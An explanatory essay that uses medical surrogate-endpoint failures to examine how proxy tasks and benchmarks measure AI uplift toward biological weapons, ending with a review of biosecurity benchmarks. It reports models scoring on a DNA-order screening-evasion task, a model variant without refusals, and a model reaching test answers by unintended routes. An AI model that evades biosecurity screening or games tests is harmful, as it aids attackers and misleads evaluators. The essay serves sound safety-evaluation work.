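Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these are associated with sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and the FDA had already approved both for arrhythmias. It seemed reasonable to expect that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test this.

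The trial's design favored the drugs. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a register entry for the trial, patients first took the drugs for a while, and only those who responded were randomized, so the researchers knew that the drugs could improve the surrogate in everyone they compared.

After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported from the final analysis. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Nonfatal events such as heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so they did not reveal the danger.

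The organizers stopped both drugs in April 1989 and kept testing a third, moricizine. In a follow-up trial, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. Doctors now use such drugs after a heart attack only with extreme caution, if at all.

If the extra beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have made no difference to survival. More people died on the drugs, so the drugs must have done harm in some other way, which the investigators could not explain.

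A proxy task can stop being a useful indicator, much as the extra beats did. A person who answers difficult laboratory questions without help probably has laboratory experience, and that experience would help them with the real work. An AI model that supplies the answers raises the person's score without giving them the experience.

#### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

The case for torcetrapib looked stronger because genetic evidence supported it. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have less heart disease. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) recounts how researchers found people in Japan with extremely high HDL and an inherited deficiency of CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Torcetrapib blocks CETP and also lowers LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, so it improves both of the usual blood measures.

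Pfizer tested torcetrapib in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. The trial was meant to last about four and a half years, but Pfizer halted it in December 2006 after an interim count, reported by MDedge at the time, showed 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without.

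The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the full results. In the trial, 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the others. The torcetrapib group had 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 deaths from other causes, compared with 35 and 20 in the other group. Pfizer ended the drug's entire development programme, according to NEJM Journal Watch, so torcetrapib never came to market. The surrogate misled a company rather than a regulator, because the trial that counted deaths was run before the drug could be approved.

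Nobody has fully explained the deaths. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that can damage blood vessels, and Rader thinks these side effects probably contributed. But in a later analysis of the trial, patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than the rest (0.9% versus 1.5%). The extra deaths from cancer and infection are even harder to explain. Rader suggests that blocking CETP might change the composition of HDL particles and weaken their role in the immune system. If so, the harm came from the same action that improved the surrogate.

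Rader also notes that, among patients on torcetrapib, those with larger rises in HDL had fewer cardiovascular events. HDL could still distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients even though the drug that raised it was harming them as a group. The trial illustrates the gap between individual-level and trial-level association.

Later evidence suggests that the surrogate would have failed even for a drug with fewer off-target effects. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues tested another CETP blocker, which also improved patients' cholesterol. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo had had a cardiovascular event. Both drugs improved the same surrogate, but the earlier one harmed patients and evacetrapib did not reduce cardiovascular events.

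AI models can have side effects too. Two models might raise success on a harmless task equally, even though one admits when it is unsure and the other invents an answer. On a longer task with no expert to catch mistakes, people using the model that invents answers could do worse than people with no model. A side effect can also be helpful, for instance if a model keeps people from giving up on a long project.

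#### Fluoride and bone density

Osteoporosis thins bones, which makes them break more easily. In the 1980s, most treatments could only slow further bone loss, but sodium fluoride made the body build new bone. There was almost no good evidence on whether this prevented fractures, so the US National Institutes of Health asked for trials to count them.

In one such trial, 202 women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures took calcium and either fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, near the hip. But DeMets reports 163 new spinal fractures with fluoride and 136 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. DeMets also reports 72 fractures elsewhere in the body with fluoride and 24 with placebo.

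Lindsay (1990), in *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial published with the trial, inferred that the new bone was structurally unsound. Fluoride gets into the mineral crystals of bone and changes their size and shape, and the bone that forms can be disorganized, like that of an immature skeleton. A density scan measures how much mineral there is but not how well it is organized. The change in density also varied by site, with a 4% fall in the shaft of a forearm bone, which consists mostly of dense outer bone.

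Lindsay concluded that fluoride at this dose was neither safe nor effective, and that a rise in bone mass under fluoride could not stand in for fewer fractures. He left open whether lower doses or slow-release capsules might work better. Ten years later, Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the available trials and again found that fluoride made spines denser but did not reduce spinal fractures. Higher doses increased fractures elsewhere in the body.

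In December 2025, however, the FDA accepted the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate for fractures in trials of new osteoporosis drugs for postmenopausal women. The decision drew on 52 randomized trials, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. It came 12 years after the validation project began, according to the Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis*.

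Fluoride would probably have looked like an excellent drug if judged by hip density alone. That does not make the FDA's decision wrong, because many trials now link density to fractures. But the link holds only if the new bone is about as strong as ordinary bone of the same density, which might not be true for a drug that builds bone in an unfamiliar way.

Evaluators who grade written plans can also confuse quantity with quality. A model can make a novice's plan longer, tidier and more technical, and graders may reward this even if one wrong step would make the plan fail. Fluent technical writing is much weaker evidence that the writer understands the subject when a model has helped, so a grading scheme that worked for unaided plans may not work for assisted ones.

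### Surrogates that got the size wrong

A regulator can use a surrogate that exaggerates a drug's benefit if the size of the exaggeration is roughly known, by requiring a larger effect on the surrogate before approving the drug. This is the idea behind the surrogate threshold effect. Requiring a larger effect doesn't help when a drug improves the surrogate but makes patients worse. For example, requiring Pfizer's torcetrapib to raise HDL even further would not have made it safe.

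#### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Its breast cancer trials measured *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for how long patients live. Most women with metastatic breast cancer die of the growing cancer, so a drug that slows its growth ought to help them live longer. The trials usually detected growth on scans, which takes far less time than waiting to compare deaths.

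Miller, Wang and colleagues (2007) reported E2100, the trial that led to approval, in *Paclitaxel plus Bevacizumab versus Paclitaxel Alone for Metastatic Breast Cancer*. They randomly assigned 722 patients to paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, with or without bevacizumab. Bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Among the patients who met all the entry criteria, 243 of 347 had died in the bevacizumab group and 240 of 326 in the paclitaxel-only group. Median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

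The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, though some thought that so long a delay in the cancer's growth was a benefit in itself. The FDA approved the drug for breast cancer in February 2008, on condition that two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, confirmed the result. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), the FDA memo that recommended reversing the approval, describes what happened next. The last column of the table comes from *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* (Rossari, Metzger-Filho and colleagues, 2012).

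| Trial | Added delay in progression (median) | Significantly longer survival? | Patients who got bevacizumab later |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | 5.5 months | No | Trial rules forbade it |
| AVADO (higher dose) | 0.9 months | No | 40% |
| RIBBON1, with a taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 months | No | About 60% across the trial |
| RIBBON1, with capecitabine | 2.9 months | No | About 60% across the trial |

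The surrogate failed in two ways. First, other trials found a shorter delay. The FDA had relied on an early analysis of E2100, made when 65% of the planned events had occurred, and Pazdur suspects that this analysis overstated the drug's effect by chance. He found no evidence that bevacizumab worked especially well with paclitaxel, the chemotherapy used in E2100, which could also have explained the difference.

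The delay also did not lead to longer survival. Rossari and colleagues pooled the three trials and found that bevacizumab cut the rate of progression or death by 30%, but the death rate by only 5%. The confidence interval for the death rate ran from a 15% reduction to a 6% increase, so a small survival gain is still possible. Many patients in AVADO and RIBBON1 received bevacizumab later on, which could have hidden a gain. But this can't fully explain the result, because E2100 did not allow such crossover and had the longest delay, yet it showed no significant gain either.

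Patients suffered side effects that included bleeding, heart attacks and strokes. Pazdur's memo attributes the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials to the drug. The advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in July 2010. Genentech appealed, and after a two-day hearing in June 2011 the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, according to R&D World. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, then revoked the approval for breast cancer. She found that the later trials had not verified the benefit seen in E2100, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*. Regulators in several other countries had the same data and kept the drug on the market for breast cancer.

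An uplift trial has this weakness if it measures how far or how fast novices progress. A model could get people through the early steps weeks sooner without changing how many finish. Uplift trials can also have a form of crossover, in which participants in the comparison group secretly use AI and make the model's effect look smaller than it is. A striking first result from a small trial, like the early analysis of E2100, is likely to shrink when someone repeats the trial.

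#### Radioactive beads for liver tumours

Cancer specialists still argue about whether delayed progression can stand in for longer survival. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) reviews treatments in which doctors send tiny radioactive beads through the arteries into a liver tumour. In one trial, PREMIERE, the beads held back primary liver cancer for a median of 26 months, against 6.8 months for chemotherapy delivered through the arteries. Patients given the beads did not live longer, but the trial was small and ran at a single hospital, so it could have missed a real survival benefit.

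Three other trials tested a similar treatment in people whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Adding beads to chemotherapy delayed the growth of the liver tumours but did not significantly delay the growth of the cancer as a whole, and a later report found no notable gain in survival. This fits the diagram in which a disease has several paths and the treatment blocks only one, since tumours outside the liver could keep growing. But this doesn't fully explain the results for this kind of treatment, because in another trial, EPOCH, the beads did delay progression overall and survival still did not improve significantly.

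Gonzalez and colleagues argue that survival data take too long to collect and that destroying the tumour is what matters to patients and doctors, so they do not conclude that the treatment has failed. Their argument has some merit, because controlling a liver tumour can keep a patient eligible for a transplant, and a trial with few patients may never detect a modest survival gain. But if destroying the tumour becomes the goal, the surrogate becomes the true endpoint, and no survival result could count against it. According to the review itself, only about 23% of cancer surrogates have a strong trial-level association with survival (an R² of at least 0.85).

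A proxy task that covers one stage of a long project is as incomplete as a scan of the liver alone, because people who pass that stage may still fail at a later one. Evaluators can also start treating the proxy as the goal, for instance by reporting a model as "safe" when they mean only that it did not raise scores on one test.

### A surrogate that nearly hid a benefit

All these surrogates made a treatment look better than it was. This is probably partly because companies usually abandon a drug that doesn't improve the surrogate before running a large trial that counts deaths or fractures. If some of the abandoned drugs would have saved lives, nobody found out. The record of medical surrogates therefore probably understates how often a surrogate misses a real benefit, which is the error that matters most for a rule-out inference.

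In one exception, researchers avoided being misled by a surrogate because they continued the trial. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and tiny bulges called microaneurysms can appear in them long before a patient loses any sight. A trial compared strict and ordinary control of blood sugar in 1,441 people with diabetes, who were followed for an average of six years. As DeMets reports, the early trend in microaneurysms went against strict control, but longer follow-up showed that it clearly reduced both visual impairment and the need for laser surgery. Had the researchers relied on the early trend, they might have abandoned a treatment that protects sight.

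A short uplift trial could go wrong in the same way. People with a model may fall behind at first, while they learn what to ask and waste time on bad suggestions, and then overtake those without one later. If the trial ends before that happens, the evaluator will report that the model made no difference, or even slowed people down.

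## How medicine accepts a surrogate, and what it does when the outcome cannot be tested

HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a patient's blood, is one of the most trusted surrogates in medicine. The FDA now approves new HIV drugs based on viral load, without waiting to see whether patients fall ill or die. It took trials with thousands of patients to establish that trust, which still extends only to certain drugs.

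### How HIV viral load earned acceptance

Untreated HIV gradually destroys the immune system. Doctors track the damage by counting CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell. They diagnose AIDS when the count drops below 200 per cubic millimetre of blood, or when the patient develops certain infections or cancers. Before 1997, a company that wanted regular approval for an HIV drug had to show that it delayed progression to AIDS or prevented deaths. Most HIV drugs reached patients sooner, under a provisional *accelerated approval* based on CD4 counts or viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Then drug combinations began to work so well that far fewer patients fell ill, and regulators could no longer feasibly require a trial that counted illnesses for every drug.

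In 1996 and 1997, scientists from companies, universities and government reviewed existing trials. The FDA's guide for drug makers, *Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1 Infection* (2015), summarizes their findings from more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell early had a lower risk of illness and death, whatever their initial CD4 count, initial viral load, previous drugs or current treatment. *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint* (1999) reports that the risk was already lower after a fall of about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, which leaves about a third of the virus and is roughly the test's margin of error. Patients with larger and longer-lasting falls had even lower risks.

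Most of the analyses in the 1999 paper pooled patients on different treatments, so they were better evidence of an individual-level association than of a trial-level one. In July 1997, the FDA asked its advisers whether viral load could support drug approval, at a public hearing that Levin (1997) attended and reported on. The advisers agreed that a fall in viral load over 24 weeks would be enough for accelerated approval, and that suppression for at least 48 weeks would be enough for regular approval. They also wanted CD4 counts to change in keeping with viral load, which gave reviewers a second measure to check against.

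Trial-level evidence came next, from an analysis of 12 trials that had counted illness and death. When the fall in viral load differed by 0.5 between a trial's two arms, the speed of disease progression differed too. In another trial, SMART, patients treated continuously had a lower risk of progression than patients who could stop treatment until their CD4 count had dropped to a set level. Viral load was still only a rough guide to the size of a benefit, because two comparisons of treatments could show similar differences in viral load but different effects on AIDS and death.

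Between 1997 and 2015, 13 HIV drugs won accelerated approval on 24-week results, and all 13 still suppressed the virus at 48 weeks and beyond. The FDA then decided that it could give regular approval from the start. The 48-week trials measured viral load again, not illness or death. An earlier FDA guide, *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements*, treats the 24-week fall in viral load as a surrogate for longer suppression. The record of these 13 drugs therefore shows that early suppression predicts later suppression. The evidence linking suppression to survival comes from the older trials, in which patients died.

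#### How far the acceptance reaches

The 2015 guide covers antiviral drugs for people who already have HIV. It does not cover drugs that prevent infection, or drugs that treat the effects of a damaged immune system without acting on the virus. Even among antivirals, the required measurement depends on the patient. Trials in people starting treatment need 48 weeks of data. For people whose virus resists so many drugs that no available combination can suppress it, the FDA looks for a response within two weeks, with a follow-up at 24 weeks.

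The acceptance does not carry over to other viruses either, so researchers have to establish a surrogate for each one. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* lists suppression of the virus in the blood as the measure for HIV and hepatitis B and C, and how fast the body clears the virus as the measure for Ebola and the virus that causes COVID-19.

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists a disease, a patient group and usually a type of drug for each surrogate. The agency labels many surrogates, including blood pressure, "mechanism agnostic", meaning they are not tied to one type of drug. Bone density has an unusual condition attached. A company can use it to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men only after the same drug has prevented spinal fractures, the true endpoint, in postmenopausal women.

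To copy the HIV case, evaluators would need a dozen or so trials that measured both uplift on the proxy task and success at the target task, and for weapons they can't have even one. AI uplift also lacks a common mechanism. HIV drugs attack the virus that causes the disease, so there are few ways for a drug to lower viral load without helping the patient. An AI model can explain a concept, plan a project, read a photograph or talk somebody out of giving up, and the next model may be better at some of these and worse at others. Evaluators might do better with a narrow claim, such as that a proxy measures help with fixing failed experiments, than with a claim about uplift in general.

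### "Reasonably likely" surrogates and accelerated approval

The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogates by the evidence behind them. A *candidate* surrogate is still under study. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale in biology or population data, but too little evidence from clinical trials. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that changing the surrogate brings a specific benefit.

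On this scale, a proxy for building a biological weapon could be rated "reasonably likely" at best, because validation would require data on people attempting the target task. Even for that lower grade, evaluators would need a good explanation of why a model that helps with the proxy task would also help with the target task, and a resemblance between the tasks would not be enough.

Congress and the FDA did not want patients with deadly diseases to wait for surrogates to be validated. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant a drug accelerated approval if the disease is serious or life-threatening, the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the drug offers something that existing treatments do not. The company must then run confirmatory trials, which can expose a poor surrogate if they are completed. If the trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting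 the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of its table of surrogates.

#### The record in cancer

Cancer drugs received more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 of these approvals, granted from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular drug in a particular cancer. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no significant gain for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown, often because the trial had no comparison group or had not run long enough. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, and companies had withdrawn 16. Only 25 of the 51 converted approvals had evidence of longer survival.

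Naci and colleagues estimate that older Americans on Medicare gained about 76,000 years of life from early access to these drugs, and that three of the 90 early approvals account for 68% of the gain. A regulator that insisted on survival data would have delayed those three as well.

Quality of life also matters to patients. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) counted either longer survival or better quality of life as a clinical benefit for 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, according to a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that 9 of the 29 converted approvals had shown neither benefit.

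When the FDA converts a cancer drug to regular approval without evidence that it lengthens survival, that evidence seldom appears later. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, examined 77 confirmatory trials behind conversions between 1992 and 2021. At the time of conversion, 25 had shown longer survival. Over a median of five more years, only 7 others did. The drugs in the other trials may still help, because a trial can miss a modest gain.

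In 52 of the 77 trials, the evidence at conversion again came from a surrogate. HIV drugs were also converted on surrogate evidence, but older trials had already tied suppression of the virus to survival. Naci and colleagues note that the surrogates used in cancer are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life. Confirming one surrogate with another therefore adds much less in cancer than it did in HIV.

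Confirmation is also slow. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* gives a median of 3.1 years from accelerated approval to full approval, and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Regulators may also be asking for confirmation less often. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on an analysis of 385 cancer approvals. The share with survival as the main measure fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share based on tumour shrinkage rose from 10% to 42.6%. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were regular ones from the start, which don't carry the same requirement for a confirmatory trial.

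AI developers could borrow this two-step process by treating a written test as provisional and following it with a laboratory trial on harmless materials. The trial would be worth doing because it measures things the written test can't, but, as with many of the cancer drugs, one surrogate would be used to confirm another. The cancer record also suggests setting the date and the measure of the follow-up in advance. For an AI model, the follow-up would have to happen in much less than three years.

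### The Animal Rule

Some medicines are meant for emergencies that no trial may create. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, and nobody may infect volunteers with it to see whether a drug saves them. In 2002 the FDA adopted the *Animal Rule*, which lets it approve a product against a lethal biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent because the product works in animals. The rule applies only when human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and field trials are not feasible. Companies still have to test safety in people. The animal evidence has to meet four conditions:

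- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent harms people and how the product prevents that harm.
- The product works in more than one animal species that should respond as humans do. One species is enough if researchers understand it well enough to predict the human response.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival.
- Data from animals and people allow researchers to choose a dose that should work in people.

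The smallpox drug tecovirimat won approval this way in 2018. In the main studies, the company used monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox, which are diseases related to smallpox. Most of the treated animals lived, while most of the untreated ones died. To set the human dose, researchers compared drug levels in people's blood with the levels that had protected animals. The safety data came from 359 healthy volunteers.

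Outbreaks of mpox, which the monkeypox virus causes in humans, later provided a partial check on the animal evidence. In PALM007, a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, tecovirimat did not heal skin lesions significantly faster than a placebo. This does not show that the drug would fail against smallpox. Only 1.7% of the patients died, so the trial provided little evidence about survival, and the animals had received the drug within days of infection, before many patients would reach a hospital. Still, critics of animal evidence had warned of this kind of result, and the patients had the same virus as the monkeys.

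#### Whether a proxy task could meet the four conditions

Researchers who test an anthrax vaccine in animals use the real agent, so they observe the true endpoint, death from anthrax, but in the wrong species. In a proxy task, people do harmless work in place of the dangerous work, so the evaluator never observes the true endpoint.

Evaluators can partly understand the mechanism by watching novices fail at harmless laboratory work and seeing which of those failures a model prevents. They know much less about what would stop a novice attacker, because they can't watch one.

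Evaluators could technically meet the two-species condition by using several different proxies, but agreement between them would mean little if they shared a weakness, such as using materials that somebody else had already bought. The stroke drug NXY-059 reduced brain damage in both rats and marmosets, but it did not help patients in a trial of more than 3,000 people reported in 2007. Adding a second species did not remove the weakness of the animal tests, which mostly used young animals that were healthy before the stroke and got the drug quickly.

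A laboratory trial that counts finished tasks comes closer to meeting the condition about endpoints than a planning exercise does, because an attacker would need to finish the work. Having a specialist score a written plan is more like measuring an animal's temperature than recording whether the animal survived.

The counterpart of a dose is how long and how skilfully people use a model. Evaluators could vary both in a harmless trial, by giving some participants training or more time, and see whether uplift keeps growing. The results could help them estimate uplift for users who are more persistent than their volunteers. This may be the easiest of the four conditions to work towards, although it would take larger trials than any run so far.

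Even a proxy that met all four conditions would support only one kind of conclusion. The Animal Rule lets the FDA infer that a product works in people because it worked in animals, which resembles a rule-in inference. A rule-out inference would need a standard for concluding that a product has no effect in people because it had none in animals, and the Animal Rule doesn't offer one. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Before tecovirimat, smallpox had no approved treatment, so a patient who took the drug without benefit would be little worse off. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model gives no uplift, a developer may leave out safeguards it would otherwise have used.

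### Vaccines and the immune response

Regulators often have to judge a vaccine without a trial that measures whether it prevents disease, because the disease is rare or because an effective vaccine already exists and withholding it would be wrong. They rely on a *correlate of protection*, an immune measurement (usually the level of antibodies in the blood) that predicts whether a person will be protected. To find one, researchers run a trial in which some people catch the disease, then compare the antibody levels of those who fell ill with those of people who didn't.

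A known correlate of protection makes *immunobridging* possible. A company gives its new vaccine to volunteers, measures their antibodies, and shows that the response reaches a protective threshold or matches the response to a vaccine that already works. The FDA can then infer protection without anyone in the trial having been exposed to the disease. For polio, it accepts a comparison of immune responses without requiring a fixed threshold.

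The FDA's table of surrogates shows that the link between antibodies and protection can come from quite different places:

| Vaccine | What connects antibodies to protection |
|---|---|
| Hepatitis B (all known subtypes) | A fixed threshold of 10 mIU/mL, a standard unit for antibodies |
| Tick-borne encephalitis | Confirmation from the vaccine's effectiveness in ordinary use |
| H5N1 bird flu | A link found in people for a related vaccine, such as one against seasonal flu made with the same technology |
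| Mpox | Studies that exposed vaccinated animals to infection |
| Chikungunya | A threshold from monkeys that received antibodies instead of the vaccine |
| Anthrax | The Animal Rule |

Bird flu is the most useful of these examples for AI evaluators. H5N1 infects too few people for an ordinary vaccine trial, so the FDA allows companies to infer protection from antibody levels, using the link between antibodies and illness in seasonal flu, which infects millions. The inference is plausible because the viruses are related, the antibodies work in similar ways, and the company makes both vaccines the same way. Nobody has been able to check it in an H5N1 pandemic.

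Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift on pairs of harmless tasks. Evaluators who did so would be looking for "correlates of uplift" that they could apply to the target task in the same way. Instead of a related virus and the same technology, they would need tasks that demand the same skills and models that help in the same way. These similarities are much harder to establish than the ones for flu. Virologists can compare two flu viruses gene by gene, but evaluators have no agreed measure of how similar two laboratory projects are for a novice.

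The evidence for the anthrax vaccine combines both precedents. Animal studies show what antibody level is associated with survival, and a trial in people shows whether the vaccine produces that level. Both are needed. Uplift trials resemble the human trial because they measure a response in people without showing how large a response matters. Evaluators have no equivalent of the animal studies, so they can report that a model raised success on a proxy by 10 percentage points without knowing whether that increase is enough to be dangerous.

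A low reading is harder still to interpret. Healthy people who respond well to the hepatitis B vaccine usually stay protected after their antibodies fall below the threshold, because their immune system remembers the virus and can make more antibodies. A low level years after vaccination is therefore poor evidence that protection has gone, even though a high level is good evidence of protection. Doctors know this because they followed vaccinated people for decades and found that they rarely fell ill.

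## Written tests and planning exercises

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to different models. Building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by SecureBio, a research group that writes many of the biology benchmarks. Running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions, and SecureBio expects researchers to repeat one perhaps once a year. Trials in which people work on paper or at a computer are a compromise between benchmarks and laboratory trials.

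### Tests that a model takes alone

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is explicitly a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure this knowledge without publishing any of it. They wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to, lies close to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, and removed anything sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A later version has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on getting models to withhold unwanted knowledge.

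Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the right sequence of steps. WMDP was therefore useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities while models did badly on it. But in 2024 GPT-4 got about 82% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, and the scores of today's leading models on that part have little room left to rise.

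Researchers still use WMDP to test *unlearning*, the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. An ordinary model that can't answer the questions probably doesn't know the subject, but a model trained to fail them may still know related, more dangerous material. But Li and colleagues report that models with lower scores were also less capable of helping with misuse, which is some evidence that the unlearning extends beyond the questions.

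LAB-Bench covers ordinary research skills, such as reading scientific figures, searching databases and finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. When it came out in 2024, human biologists did better than the models on most of it. By mid-2025, the best model that Zhang and colleagues tested got 60.5% of the answers right. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, however. OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions about protocols into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). That probably improved the test, but scores on the two versions can't be compared.

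The Virology Capabilities Test is more specialized, with 322 questions about practical virology, some with images. It leaves out openly hazardous material. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, could use anything except AI or colleagues, and got about 22% right. In April 2026, SecureBio (2026) tested GPT-5.5 before its release and reported a score of 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

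Models still get nearly half the questions on this test wrong, so their scores can keep rising. But no human scores are higher than theirs, so it is hard to say what a rise from 54% to 70% would mean in practice. SecureBio has also written a harder benchmark, World Class Biology, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. Harder questions leave more room for scores to rise, but they may be less relevant to the threat, because an ordinary mistake is more likely to stop a novice in a laboratory than a gap in knowledge that most professors of biology share.

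#### Tests of models as agents

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, or ABC-Bench, tests models as *agents*, which can run code, use software and sometimes search the web. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks. In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence. Screening Evasion concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, the model writes code to operate a laboratory robot. A program marks the answers and gives partial credit.

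For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, who also had at least two years of programming behind them. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of four models from 2026:

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
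| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | Refused | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot are close to saturation, since at least one model has a perfect score on each. Screening Evasion is harder, probably because there is no published method to follow. In June 2026, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals set a record on SecureBio's test of this skill. However, SecureBio judged that the approach it found would be inconvenient for an attacker.

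The expert averages are a poor basis for comparison because only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task and their scores varied widely. On Screening Evasion, for example, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.39, nearly twice the expert average of 0.22, but it beat only 7 of the 13 experts (54%). The other six must have scored at least 0.39 each, so the seven it beat averaged less than 0.1.

Liu and colleagues also suspect that their experts could have done better. Biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated program or by hand, but the test required a script, and several experts lost points through programming mistakes. The gap between models and experts therefore partly reflects programming skill, which may matter little to someone working in a laboratory.

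### Why a score can differ from the capability

Leaked answers can make a score too high. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may memorize them in training or look them up during the test without knowing the subject. *ICCU* notes that the knowledge in WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary training data, but this overlap differs from a leak because a model that has learned virology from textbooks does know virology. Test writers keep some questions private to prevent leaks, and add marker text to their files to make leaks easier to detect.

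Leakage doesn't always change a score much. On BrowseComp, a web research test outside biology, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers by unintended routes. With the leaks blocked, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a test with 60 questions, though, losing three answers would lower the score by 5 percentage points.

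Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. A model may do much better with suitable software, clearer instructions or extra training, so SecureBio regards most scores as lower bounds. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini-high succeeded more often with a real robot than in ABC-Bench's simulated test. Liu and colleagues think this is because an assistant kept showing it the error messages until its code ran, whereas in the simulation it often failed to check its own work. Small changes can also affect scores. SecureBio reported 53% for GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology in April 2026 and about 59% in June, perhaps because SecureBio had tested a different version or given the model different tools.

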